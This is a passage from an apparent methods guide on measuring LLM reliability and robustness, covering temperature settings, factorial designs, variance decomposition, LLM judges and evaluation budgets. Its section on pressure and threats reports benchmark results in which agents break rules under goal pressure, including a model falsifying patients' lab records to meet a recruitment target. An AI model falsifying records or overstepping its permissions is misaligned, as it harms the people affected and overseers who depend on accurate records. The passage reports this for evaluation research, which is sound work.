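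Other systems accept the setting and ignore it, which is harder to notice. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, requested temperature zero on every call. Its requests to OpenAI's reasoning models went through an intermediary service and produced no error, but the temperature had no effect. According to DeepSeek's documentation, which the study quotes, setting a temperature for its reasoning model "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect".

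A paper that reports temperature zero may have tested some of its models at the provider's default temperature. "Nonzero temperature" often means this default too, whether or not the evaluator knows its value. If a benchmark compares a chat model at temperature zero with a reasoning model at its default, it compares a greedy response with a sampled one. Evaluators should record both the temperature they requested and whether the provider applied it.

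### Choosing a temperature

The main arguments for temperature zero are cost and reproducibility. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on questions about compass directions. With temperature zero and a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three repeats to predict, to within a range of 0.01, the average score of the same number of future repeats. They recommend these settings unless the evaluator wants creative answers or needs to test the defaults. But their questions called for very short answers, so evaluations with long reasoning traces may need more repeats. Switching to these settings also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger of their two benchmarks from 0.55 to 0.59.

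Temperature zero is also useful for checking whether a software update has changed an agent's behaviour, since sampling would produce many differences unrelated to the update. But exact reproducibility does not require temperature zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a seed controls the random draws and batch-invariant serving controls the numerical differences. An evaluator who runs the model on her own servers can use both, and so sample at any temperature and still replay each run.

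The argument for testing at the deployment setting is that users will use the model at that setting. If the airline samples at T = 1, only runs at T = 1 show how often the agent will wrongly deny a refund. Yuan and colleagues also recommend repeated sampling when the evaluator has the resources, and FP32 when reporting a single greedy run.

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Temperature zero, one run | Does the greedy response succeed on this server today? |
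| Temperature zero, several runs | How much does the outcome vary without random sampling? |
| Deployment setting, several runs | How often will users see a success, and how far do repeated runs agree? |
| Deployment setting, token probabilities | What is the exact success rate for a single-token answer? |

Evaluators should report results at different temperatures separately. Messing compares temperature to a dose, which a researcher chooses instead of drawing at random. If the refund agent succeeds in 60% of runs at T = 1 and in none at temperature zero, the average of 30% doesn't describe the agent at either setting.

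## Changing the conditions of a fixed scenario to measure robustness

A robustness test compares a model's success rate on a base scenario with its success rates on copies that each differ from the base in a stated way, so the test is reliable only if the copies are well made.

### Building matched versions

The refund agent's evaluator first writes down which features she could change and what a good agent should do after each change. Rewording the request is a meaning-preserving variation, as is reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, so the decision should stay the same. A *substantive* change alters something that may rightly affect behaviour, such as the stakes, the authority of the person giving instructions, a threat or a tool fault. If the order database fails, for example, the agent should perhaps pass the case to a human. The evaluator would then need to interpret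 a lower approval rate rather than automatically count it as a robustness failure.

The same change can be substantive or meaning-preserving, depending on what the evaluator scores. If a customer's refund claim rises from £50 to £5,000, the agent may reasonably check the order twice, but it should still approve a valid claim. The change is therefore substantive if the score counts checks, but meaning-preserving if it is based on the decision. The evaluator should decide which kind of change it is before seeing any results, since it is easy to think of a good reason for a shift afterwards.

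Each copy should differ from the base version only in the listed feature, which is hard to do. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appears in a list. One prompt put the question before the list and the other put it after. They call this a simple rewording but also note that the main change was the position of the list. If accuracy differs, either the position or the new wording could be responsible.

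Large studies usually have a language model write the reworded copies, so they also need to check that the meaning survived. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. It supports the quality of the paraphrases by reporting that models gave more distinct answers to a question as more paraphrases were added. But adding a paraphrase can never lower the number of distinct answers, and a paraphrase that changed the question would also raise it. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which is slightly better evidence, although both could have drifted from the original by the same amount. People could check more directly by reading a random sample of originals and paraphrases and judging whether the correct answer is still the same.

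The evaluator needs a single scoring rule that works for every version of the scenario. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small models with five prompt variants, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scorer read only the first character of each response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, five models each averaged between 0.71 and 0.90 with the other four variants but scored only 0.10 to 0.20 with this one, below the 0.25 or so expected from guessing. Their responses often began with a word such as "Let" or "Looking", so the scorer marked them wrong whatever answer came later. Searching the same responses for a stated final answer recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average, which shows that the scoring rule caused almost all of the apparent robustness failure.

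### One change at a time, or every combination

Suppose the refund agent can find the airline's policy either by searching the files for the passenger's word, "refund", or by noticing a file titled "Refunds". The evaluator considers two changes that should not affect the decision. The passenger might ask for her "money back" instead, and the airline might rename the file "Returned fares". The true success rates, invented for this example, are as follows.

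| | File titled "Refunds" | File titled "Returned fares" |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger asks for a "refund" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Passenger asks for her "money back" | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In a *one-at-a-time design*, the evaluator tests the base version and then each change on its own. She finds a success rate of 0.9 all three times and concludes that the agent is robust to both changes. She never tests them together, when the agent loses both routes to the policy. A *factorial design* tests every combination, so it includes the bottom-right cell. It also lets her calculate the *interaction*, which is how much the effect of one change depends on the other:

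(0.3 − 0.9) − (0.9 − 0.9) = −0.6

The first bracket is the effect of the new wording after the airline renames the file, and the second is its effect before.

An evaluator who uses a factorial design can still draw the wrong conclusion by looking only at *main effects*, meaning the effect of each change averaged over the settings of the other. The new wording has no effect on the success rate with the old title but lowers it by 0.6 with the new one. Its main effect is the average of these, −0.3, which is wrong for both titles.

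With five features that each take two values, a one-at-a-time design has 6 conditions and a full factorial has 32. But the factorial estimates each feature's effect more precisely from the same number of runs. With 96 runs, the one-at-a-time design has 16 per condition, so the evaluator estimates each effect by comparing 16 runs with 16. In the factorial, each feature takes each of its values in half of the runs, so she compares 48 with 48, and the standard error is smaller by a factor of about 1.7. A *fractional factorial* tests a balanced subset of the combinations. It needs fewer conditions, but the evaluator can no longer separate some of the interactions from the main effects.

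Interactions occur in real results too. Ball and colleagues tested each of their changes at five list lengths. When they raised the expected share of mangoes from 50% to 70%, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 70.2% on ten-item lists but rose from 12.4% to 19.0% on 30-item lists. Testing only one of these lengths would have suggested the wrong direction of effect for the other. Ball and colleagues did not combine the changes, so their results don't show whether the higher share of mangoes would have had the same effect with the list placed first.

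### Measures of robustness and their faults

Once the evaluator has a success rate for each condition, she can summarise them in several ways.

The *ratio to baseline* is the success rate in a changed condition divided by the rate in the base version. The ratio is 0.5 for an agent whose rate falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and for one whose rate falls from 0.02 to 0.01, although the second fall would affect very few passengers. The ratio also depends on which version the evaluator calls the base. For two wordings with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, it is either 0.5 or 2.

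The *worst condition* is useful when failures have serious consequences, because it shows how badly the agent does in the least favourable version tested. But an agent that succeeds 30% of the time in every condition gets the same score as one that falls from 90% in its best condition to 30% in its worst. The *range*, the gap between the best and worst conditions, distinguishes these two agents but ignores results in the conditions between them.

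The *standard deviation* uses every condition but can hide a single bad one. If nine conditions each have a success rate of 0.8 and the tenth has a rate of 0.2, the mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Five conditions at 0.92 and five at 0.56 give the same mean and standard deviation, but the worst rate is 0.56 instead of 0.2.

The range and the worst condition also depend on how many conditions the evaluator tries. An extra condition can widen the range or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it, so a study with twenty paraphrases will tend to report a wider range than one with five, even for the same model. Chance also widens the observed range. If an agent's true success rate is exactly 0.6 in every condition, its true range is zero, but its observed range will still be above zero on average and will tend to grow as conditions are added.

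| Number of conditions | 10 runs per condition | 100 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

With twenty conditions and ten runs of each, the worst observed rate averages 0.31, about half the true rate. Chance also inflates the standard deviation, although it does not keep growing as conditions are added. In this example the standard deviation would be about 0.15, when the true value is zero. None of these measures is therefore evidence of a lack of robustness until the evaluator has calculated how much spread would arise by chance.

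### How much wording and order matter

In the counting experiment, chance cannot explain the spread. Ball and colleagues ran each cell 500 times, with a new random list each time.

| Items in the list | Question before list | List before question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% |

The reported temperature is 0.7 in one place and 0.9 in another, so the exact setting is uncertain. For 20-item lists with the question first, the usual 95% margin of error is about ±4.4 percentage points. The other prompt scored 28 points higher. The margin accounts for randomness in the choice of lists and in the model's responses, but not for the evaluator's choice of prompt.

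Ball and colleagues call the resulting mistake the *fixed-effect fallacy*, which Clark described in language research in 1973. Suppose people process nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds the nouns easier. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results may be statistically significant and even replicate with new participants, because each experimenter's words really do differ in difficulty. The mistake is to generalise from those words to all nouns and verbs. In the same way, 500 answers to one prompt can support a precise claim about that prompt but not a claim that GPT-4 counts 20-item lists correctly 48% of the time.

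Whether the fallacy applies depends on which wordings the claim covers. If the airline's website always sends the agent one of two fixed templates, the evaluator can test both and doesn't need to generalise. If passengers write their own messages, the wordings she tests are a sample from a much larger population.

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) compared prompt changes with repeated sampling in nine open models, changing one feature at a time. First, the researchers used ten different prompts. Then they rearranged the answer options so that the correct one was always A, then always B, and so on. Finally, they kept the prompt and options fixed and used five seeds at a temperature of 0.7, which tests reliability. They measured agreement as the share of pairs of answers to the same question that matched. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have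 up to ten options.

| Model | Accuracy across seeds | Agreement across seeds | Agreement across option orders | Agreement across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.6–72.9% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.1–46.2% | 54.4% | 59.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 44.4–44.9% | 92.5% | 65.9% | 49.1% |

Qwen2 7B was reliable but not robust. Its answers rarely changed with the seed, but only about half of the pairs of answers matched when the prompt changed. For Llama-3.1 8B, changing the seed changed the answers almost as much as changing the prompt did.

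One of the ten prompts told the model to reply with only a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning, and it sharply lowered accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks. Messing's rule that variants should keep the same level of reasoning would exclude this prompt, and Nalbandyan and colleagues drop it from their later analysis. The agreement figures above appear to include it. Even if every pair involving that prompt disagreed, removing it would raise Qwen2 7B's agreement across prompts to only about 61%.

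Option order also affected comparisons between models. Llama-3.1 405B beat the 70B version on MMLU-Pro by about 1 point or about 12 points, depending on the order used for each model.

In their audit, Karmakar and Chatterjee found even larger ranges among ten small instruction-tuned models. They used 500 questions per cell and excluded the step-by-step variant because of the scoring problem. On SST-2, in which models label film reviews as positive or negative, the accuracy range across the other four prompts was 0.028 for Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.500 for Mistral-7B and 0.916 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The scorer may have failed to find many of the DeepSeek model's answers, because a range of 0.916 means that its worst accuracy was at most 0.084, when guessing would score about 0.5.

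Karmakar and Chatterjee also found no reliable link between a model's size and its range, with rank correlations from −0.24 to 0.47 on the five benchmarks. But with only ten models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so their study could have missed a moderate link. Either way, their advice to measure robustness directly instead of assuming that larger models are more robust is sound.

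A benchmark with one wording of each question can rank models fairly well and still overstate their accuracy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six wordings of each question, taking the most probable answer each time so that random sampling did not contribute to the differences. On average, models gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70–85% of questions. To see how this affected scores, the study drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings for each benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 models scored higher on the original wording than the middle half of their scores on these mixtures, five scored within it and one scored lower. By chance, about as many models would score below the middle half as above it. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark.

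The study suggests that models may have seen the original questions in training, but its evidence is weak. More models tended to do better on the original wording in older benchmarks, though the correlation across six benchmarks was only −0.33 and was not significant.

### Does robustness follow from accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness largely comes automatically with accuracy, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring it separately. They ran nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They tested every combination of two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the prompt and two temperatures, for a total of 24 configurations. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers matched. Across models and datasets,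 accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

When accuracy is near 100%, this relationship is partly arithmetic, because a model that answers everything correctly must also answer consistently. At an average accuracy of 99%, at most 24% of questions can be answered incorrectly in one or more of the 24 configurations, so at least 76% must have matching answers across all of them.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues anticipate this objection and compare their results with a baseline in which each configuration succeeds independently, with a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy. At 97% accuracy, the baseline predicts matching answers on 0.97^24, or 48%, of questions, whereas the models' figures on IMDB, another set of film reviews, were 81–94%. But the baseline doesn't account for differences in difficulty, so beating it mostly shows that some questions are easier than others.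 For example, a model that always answers the same 80 questions out of 100 correctly, and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 20, is perfectly consistent, yet the baseline predicts matching answers on less than 1% of questions.

In their own results, models with similar accuracy also differed widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%. Even on IMDB, where every model scored at least 95%, 6% to 19% of reviews received conflicting answers.

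The relationship also does not hold for all models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency for models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 for smaller ones. Six of its weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. This would happen if they chose the same option every time, as agent D does by denying every refund. Accuracy may predict robustness among capable models but not in a sample that includes models like these.

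The factorial design also does not settle which changes matter. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that each feature had only a small effect on accuracy, explaining at most about 0.5% of the variance in scores. But at an average accuracy of 73%, a gap of 6 percentage points between two equal groups would explain about that much, and many operators would care about a gap that size. Their tables list only main effects, so they would not show whether two changes matter only in combination. They also ran every configuration only once, at a nonzero temperature, so some of the mismatches may be due to unreliability rather than the changed conditions.

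The correlation across tasks is still a useful warning, since a model with mediocre accuracy on a task will probably be sensitive to wording as well. But it does not replace a test of that sensitivity, because an operator choosing between the two gpt-oss models for yes/no questions would have seen no difference in accuracy.

### Pressure, goals and threats

Safety researchers often change substantive conditions in a scenario to find out what leads a model to misbehave. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which builds on work by Lynch and colleagues (2025), found that models took more unsanctioned actions when their goals conflicted with those of others in the environment or when they faced a threat. An effect like this identifies a possible cause of the behaviour that an average over all the conditions would hide.

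Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this design in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They wrote 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible people, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit, and the agent has permission to edit their records. One model relabelled the 25 results as data entry errors and overwrote them.

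Each scenario has two versions with the same files, tools and rules. In the *mandated* version, the agent is ordered to ensure the outcome, while in the *incentivised* version it is told only that a good outcome would be rewarded. Li and colleagues ran 12 models once on each version of each scenario at temperature zero, for 80 runs per model, minus a few that crashed. A panel of other models rated the severity of each run, and the outcome scored was whether the agent committed an intentional violation.

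| Model | Violations, incentivised | Violations, mandated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Falsifying records is wrong in both versions, so the rate should be zero in both. A small gap between the columns is not reassuring by itself. Gemini's rates differ by only 2.5 points because it broke the rules often under both instructions.

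Across all 12 models, both versions ran properly in 473 pairs. Models committed a violation in both versions of 109 pairs, in neither version of 284, only in the mandated version of 50, and only in the incentivised version of 30. The overall violation rates were 33.6% for mandated prompts and 29.4% for incentivised ones. Although these rates differ by about 4 points, the outcome changed between versions in 17% of pairs.

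Li and colleagues call a violation that occurs only under the mandate "obedient misalignment" and one that occurs only under the incentive "proactive deception". One run per cell is too little evidence for either label. If a model broke the rules in 30% of runs whatever the prompt, two independent runs would still differ in outcome 42% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation, but earlier experiments with agents found that it does not remove it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how stable the behaviour is under sampling.

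Li and colleagues also highlight a much larger contrast between two scenarios in which the agent checks whether experimental data reach a statistical threshold and then writes a report. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a research grant. Li and colleagues suggest that the institutional setting may explain the difference. But these are separate scenarios with different files and prompts. To attribute the gap to the setting, an evaluator would have to change only the report's purpose within one scenario.

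## Separating the effect of conditions from chance

A model may break a rule under one instruction and follow it under another because the instruction affects its behavior, or because its behavior varies by chance between runs. An evaluator can measure how much each cause contributes by splitting the variance of the scores between them.

Suppose she picks one of a scenario's conditions at random, runs the model once and scores the run 1 or 0. The variance of the score then splits in two, as it did for questions in Miller's examples. This is the *law of total variance*:

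total variance = variance of p(s, c) across conditions + average of p(s, c) × (1 − p(s, c)) within conditions.

The first part is zero for a perfectly robust model, and the second is zero for a perfectly reliable one. The total alone is not enough to determine how robust or reliable a model is. When each score is 1 or 0, the total equals m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate, so two models with the same average have the same total even if they differ in robustness and reliability.

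### Two models with the same average

Model A succeeds 80% of the time in each of five conditions. Model B always succeeds in four of them and always fails in the fifth.

| Model | Success rates in the five conditions | Mean | Variance between conditions | Variance within conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

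With one run per condition, model B always produces four successes and one failure. Model A does the same with probability 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2, or about 41%, which makes it A's most common result. So an evaluator who sees four successes and one failure can't tell which kind of model she has. The result would be stronger evidence for model B if she had predicted that the fifth condition would cause the failure, because model A has only an 8% chance of failing that condition and no other.

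Running each condition twice makes it much easier to tell an effect of the conditions from chance. Model A has only a 3.4% chance of succeeding on both runs in four conditions and failing on both in the remaining one. With three runs per condition, the chance of such a split is 0.3%.

Even with ten runs per condition, model A's observed success rates will differ a little by chance. With K runs per condition, chance adds p(1 − p)/K to the variance between observed rates, or 0.016 for model A. The evaluator doesn't know p, but she can estimate this amount in each condition as p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1), where p̂ is the observed rate. The divisor is K − 1 because p̂(1 − p̂) is on average slightly smaller than p(1 − p). She then subtracts the average of these estimates from the observed variance between conditions. Here is a typical result for model A, next to the only possible result for model B.

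| Model | Successes out of ten | Observed variance between conditions | Average of p̂(1 − p̂)/9 | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 6, 9, 8 | 0.0150 | 0.0164 | −0.0014 |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 0.2000 | 0 | 0.2000 |

An estimate of a variance near zero can be negative, even though the variance itself can't be, and model A's negative estimate is no evidence that the conditions matter. Model B's estimate is 0.20 instead of 0.16 because the observed variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by four, the usual choice when five conditions are a sample from a larger population. If these five are the only conditions of interest, the right estimate is the corrected variance multiplied by 4/5, which is 0.16.

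Wang applies the same correction to questions instead of conditions. In a test on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with five answers per question, omitting the correction made one variance estimate wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding more questions can't fix this error, because chance inflates the result for every question by a similar amount.

The correction also fails if a cache returns stored responses instead of new ones. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language models scored the same responses three times, but 99.8% of the repeats were initially cached copies, so the variance between runs appeared to be zero.

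### From one scenario to many

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, extends this split to several sources of variation. For a benchmark with many scenarios, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + scenario effect + condition effect + scenario-by-condition interaction + run noise

Some requests are harder for the refund agent than others, and some wordings lower its success rate on every request. The interaction is the part of a wording's effect that differs between requests. For example, a typing error may lower the success rate for a message that contains an order number but not for one that doesn't. If the effects are independent, the total variance is the sum of their variances.

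An evaluator who tests only one scenario can't tell whether a wording hurts the agent in general or only on that request, so she can't separate the effect of the condition from its interaction with the scenario. If she runs each cell only once, she can't separate that interaction from run noise. Anand ran each cell three times to try to solve this second problem.

She also has to decide whether each factor is *random* or *fixed*. A factor is random if its values are a sample from a larger population she wants to generalise to, and fixed if she cares only about the values she tested. Messing treats questions and prompt wordings as random, and the model and temperature as fixed.

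Once she has estimated the variances from a pilot, she can project the error of a larger experiment before running it, which generalizability theorists call a *D-study* (for "decision study"). With N scenarios, V conditions of each and K runs per cell, the variance of the average score is

scenario variance/N + condition variance/V + interaction variance/(N × V) + run variance/(N × V × K).

The following variances are invented. They are for a model with an average success rate of 0.8 and a planned test of 200 scenarios and four wordings, with eight runs for each combination of scenario and wording.

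| Source | Variance in a single score | Divided by | Variance in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.0800 | 200 | 0.000400 |
| Wording | 0.0004 | 4 | 0.000100 |
| Scenario-by-wording interaction | 0.0196 | 800 | 0.000025 |
| Run | 0.0600 | 6,400 | 0.000009 |
| Total | 0.1600 | | 0.000534 |

The standard error, the square root of the last total, is 2.3 percentage points. Run noise is more than a third of the variance in a single score but less than 2% of the variance in the average, because averaging over 6,400 runs almost removes it. The wording effect is a tiny part of the variance in a single score, but averaging over only four wordings leaves a quarter of its variance. If the evaluator used only one wording, the standard error would never fall below 2 points, however many scenarios she added. If the four wordings are the only ones the airline will ever use, wording is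 a fixed factor and its row does not count toward the total.

### How much of the variance comes from the prompt

Messing applied this method to 200 questions from MMLU, using four prompts, three models and three temperatures, with eight runs for each combination. Differences between questions in the same subject category accounted for 72.2% of the variance in the average score. All the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

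*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It applied changes such as typing errors, extra spaces, added personas and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Variation within questions accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models tested, and for more than about 25% for the commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU, which Messing used, the share was over half.

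Much of the disagreement arises because the percentages measure different things. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single scores, whereas Messing divides up the variance of an average. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version of each question only once, so their prompt share includes the interaction and all the run noise. For the same model in the invented example, the prompt share is 50% when calculated their way, 12.5% without the run noise, and 23% as a share of the variance in the average score.

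Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound. They assume that run noise is negligible because decoding was nearly deterministic. Under that assumption, 100% of Model A's variance on this scenario would be attributed to the prompt, even though Model A is perfectly robust. Repeating even a sample of their cells would show how far the true share lies below the bound.

The two studies also changed the prompts in very different ways. Messing's prompts all had to keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. Romanou and colleagues' default typing-error setting gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for typos, and their padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Typing errors lowered GPT-5's average accuracy from 74.0% to 64.7% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.6% to 74.4%. Paraphrases, which are closer to Messing's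 prompts, changed Claude's accuracy by less than half a point and the Qwen models' by at most 1.2 points, although GPT-5 lost about 5 points. Romanou and colleagues note that a more aggressive set of changes would automatically raise the prompt share, so their scores can be used to compare models tested on the same changes but are not fixed properties of a model.

Their changes seem to preserve the correct answer. A language model judged 2,400 altered questions from the four riskiest kinds of change and found only five in which essential information was missing or different. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 94% of the time. But a change can disrupt the scoring even when it leaves the question intact. When Romanou and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 33% to 11%, far below the about 25%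 expected from guessing among four options. Many of the model's answers were probably not in the required form.

Messing had the same problem with a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Many of the responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt because it broke the rule about answer format. Including it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

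The choice of models probably matters too. Messing's models answered about 84% of questions correctly, while several of the open models in *Brittlebench* averaged between 43% and 66% before any changes. Those open models also had more questions on which a small disturbance could change the answer.

Neither study therefore measures how much prompts matter in general. Messing's result suggests that capable models' average MMLU scores depend little on which of several clean, equivalent prompts the evaluator chooses. For an operator whose customers type carelessly, the losses that Romanou and colleagues found for typing errors are more relevant.

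### Judges and scaffolds

Messing's second example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which language models judge whether responses are acceptable. The analysis used 141 saved responses and varied the judge and the judge's instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% overall, but its effect differed between judges, which added 12.4%. Because the responses never changed, these figures describe the robustness of the scoring, not of the models that wrote the responses.

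More questions can't make up for relying on a single judge, because a judge who favours one model will favour it on new questions too. Anand measures the consequence with the *generalizability coefficient*, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between the systems under test. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, it approaches

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance).

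On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.60 for a pool of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 for the six current models in the pool. Both are below the conventional target of 0.8. Asking judges to choose between two responses, instead of scoring each one from 0 to 5, raised the ceiling to 0.986. But with this method, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

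Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in 22 agent benchmarks, with scaffolds in place of judges. They use "reliability" to mean the generalizability coefficient, not agreement between repeated runs. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models regardless of scaffold.

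These results are consistent because the two rankings support different claims. An airline buying a finished agent can treat the scaffold as fixed, so an advantage a model gains from its scaffold is real. A developer who wants to build a new scaffold around the best model should treat the scaffold as random, which makes the same advantage a source of error.

Adding similar tasks does little to improve the ranking of models. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of them would raise the coefficient by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75.

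The size of the scaffold effect is less certain than its existence. Each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and few combinations of model, scaffold and task had repeated runs. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between model rankings under two different scaffolds at 0.151, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

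Messing finds that extra runs barely improve the estimate of a model's average score. The largest source of error in that estimate is usually the benchmark's selection of questions. Wang recommends extra runs for comparing two models on the same questions. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels the difficulty that both models share but leaves the run noise of both, which extra runs reduce.

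After this cancellation, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one sixth.

Pairing and averaging work best together. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 questions. If two models each solve about half of them, and the evaluator ignores the pairing and uses one answer per question, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many answers alone reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

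Temperature also affects the balance between the two kinds of noise. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what a program does, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while their total stayed about the same. This fits Miller's true/false example, in which setting the temperature to zero only moved variance from runs to questions. Extra runs therefore reduce the total noise more at the higher temperature.

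Wang's results come only from benchmarks that score correctness, so the balance may differ for risky or unusual behaviour. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator also needs to decide how large a difference matters.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If the evaluator wants to know how often the agent succeeds on one request in one wording, she should use all the runs on that combination. If the airline uses two fixed templates and she wants to know whether the agent treats them differently, she should divide the runs equally between them.

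If passengers write their own messages, she also needs enough wordings to represent them. She can estimate the variance between wordings most precisely when the number of runs per wording is roughly the average of p(1 − p) divided by that variance. Suppose the average of p(1 − p) is 0.14. If success rates vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, she needs about six runs per wording, so 100 runs would cover 16 wordings. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, she needs about 56 runs per wording, and 100 runs are too few to estimate the variance. She won't know the standard deviation in advance, so she needs a pilot or a reasonable guess.

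Running many scenarios once each is usually the best way to estimate an average score that should hold for new scenarios and new wordings. The next table shows five ways to divide 1,000 runs, using the invented variances from the earlier example.

| Scenarios | Wordings | Runs per cell | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10, all used on every scenario | 1 | 3.0 |
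| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 2, both used on every scenario | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 10, each used on 100 scenarios | 1 | 1.4 |

The last design does best because it samples many scenarios and many wordings. But it tests each scenario in only one wording, so the evaluator can't tell which scenarios are sensitive to wording. If she cares only about the benchmark's 100 scenarios, the variance between scenarios doesn't add to the standard error. Ten wordings with one run each then give a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for one wording with ten runs.

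Messing tested this kind of planning on MMLU. Running each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation based on a pilot. Running each question once with one prompt worked well until it had used all 200 questions, and then stopped improving. The pilot-based allocation added new prompts at that point, and at the larger budgets its error was about half that of the single-run plan.

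On the safety benchmark, where judges were the main source of variance, Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%.

To measure the average effect of a change, such as adding typing errors, the evaluator should run the same scenarios with and without it. This cancels out the difficulty of each scenario but not the interaction between scenario and change, so extra scenarios still reduce the error more than extra runs. With the invented variances and 1,000 runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points for 500 scenarios run once in each version, and 3.2 points for 50 scenarios run ten times in each version. To find out which scenarios the change affects,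 the evaluator needs at least two runs of each scenario in each version, and many more for any scenario about which she wants to make a separate claim.

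## What to resample in a bootstrap interval

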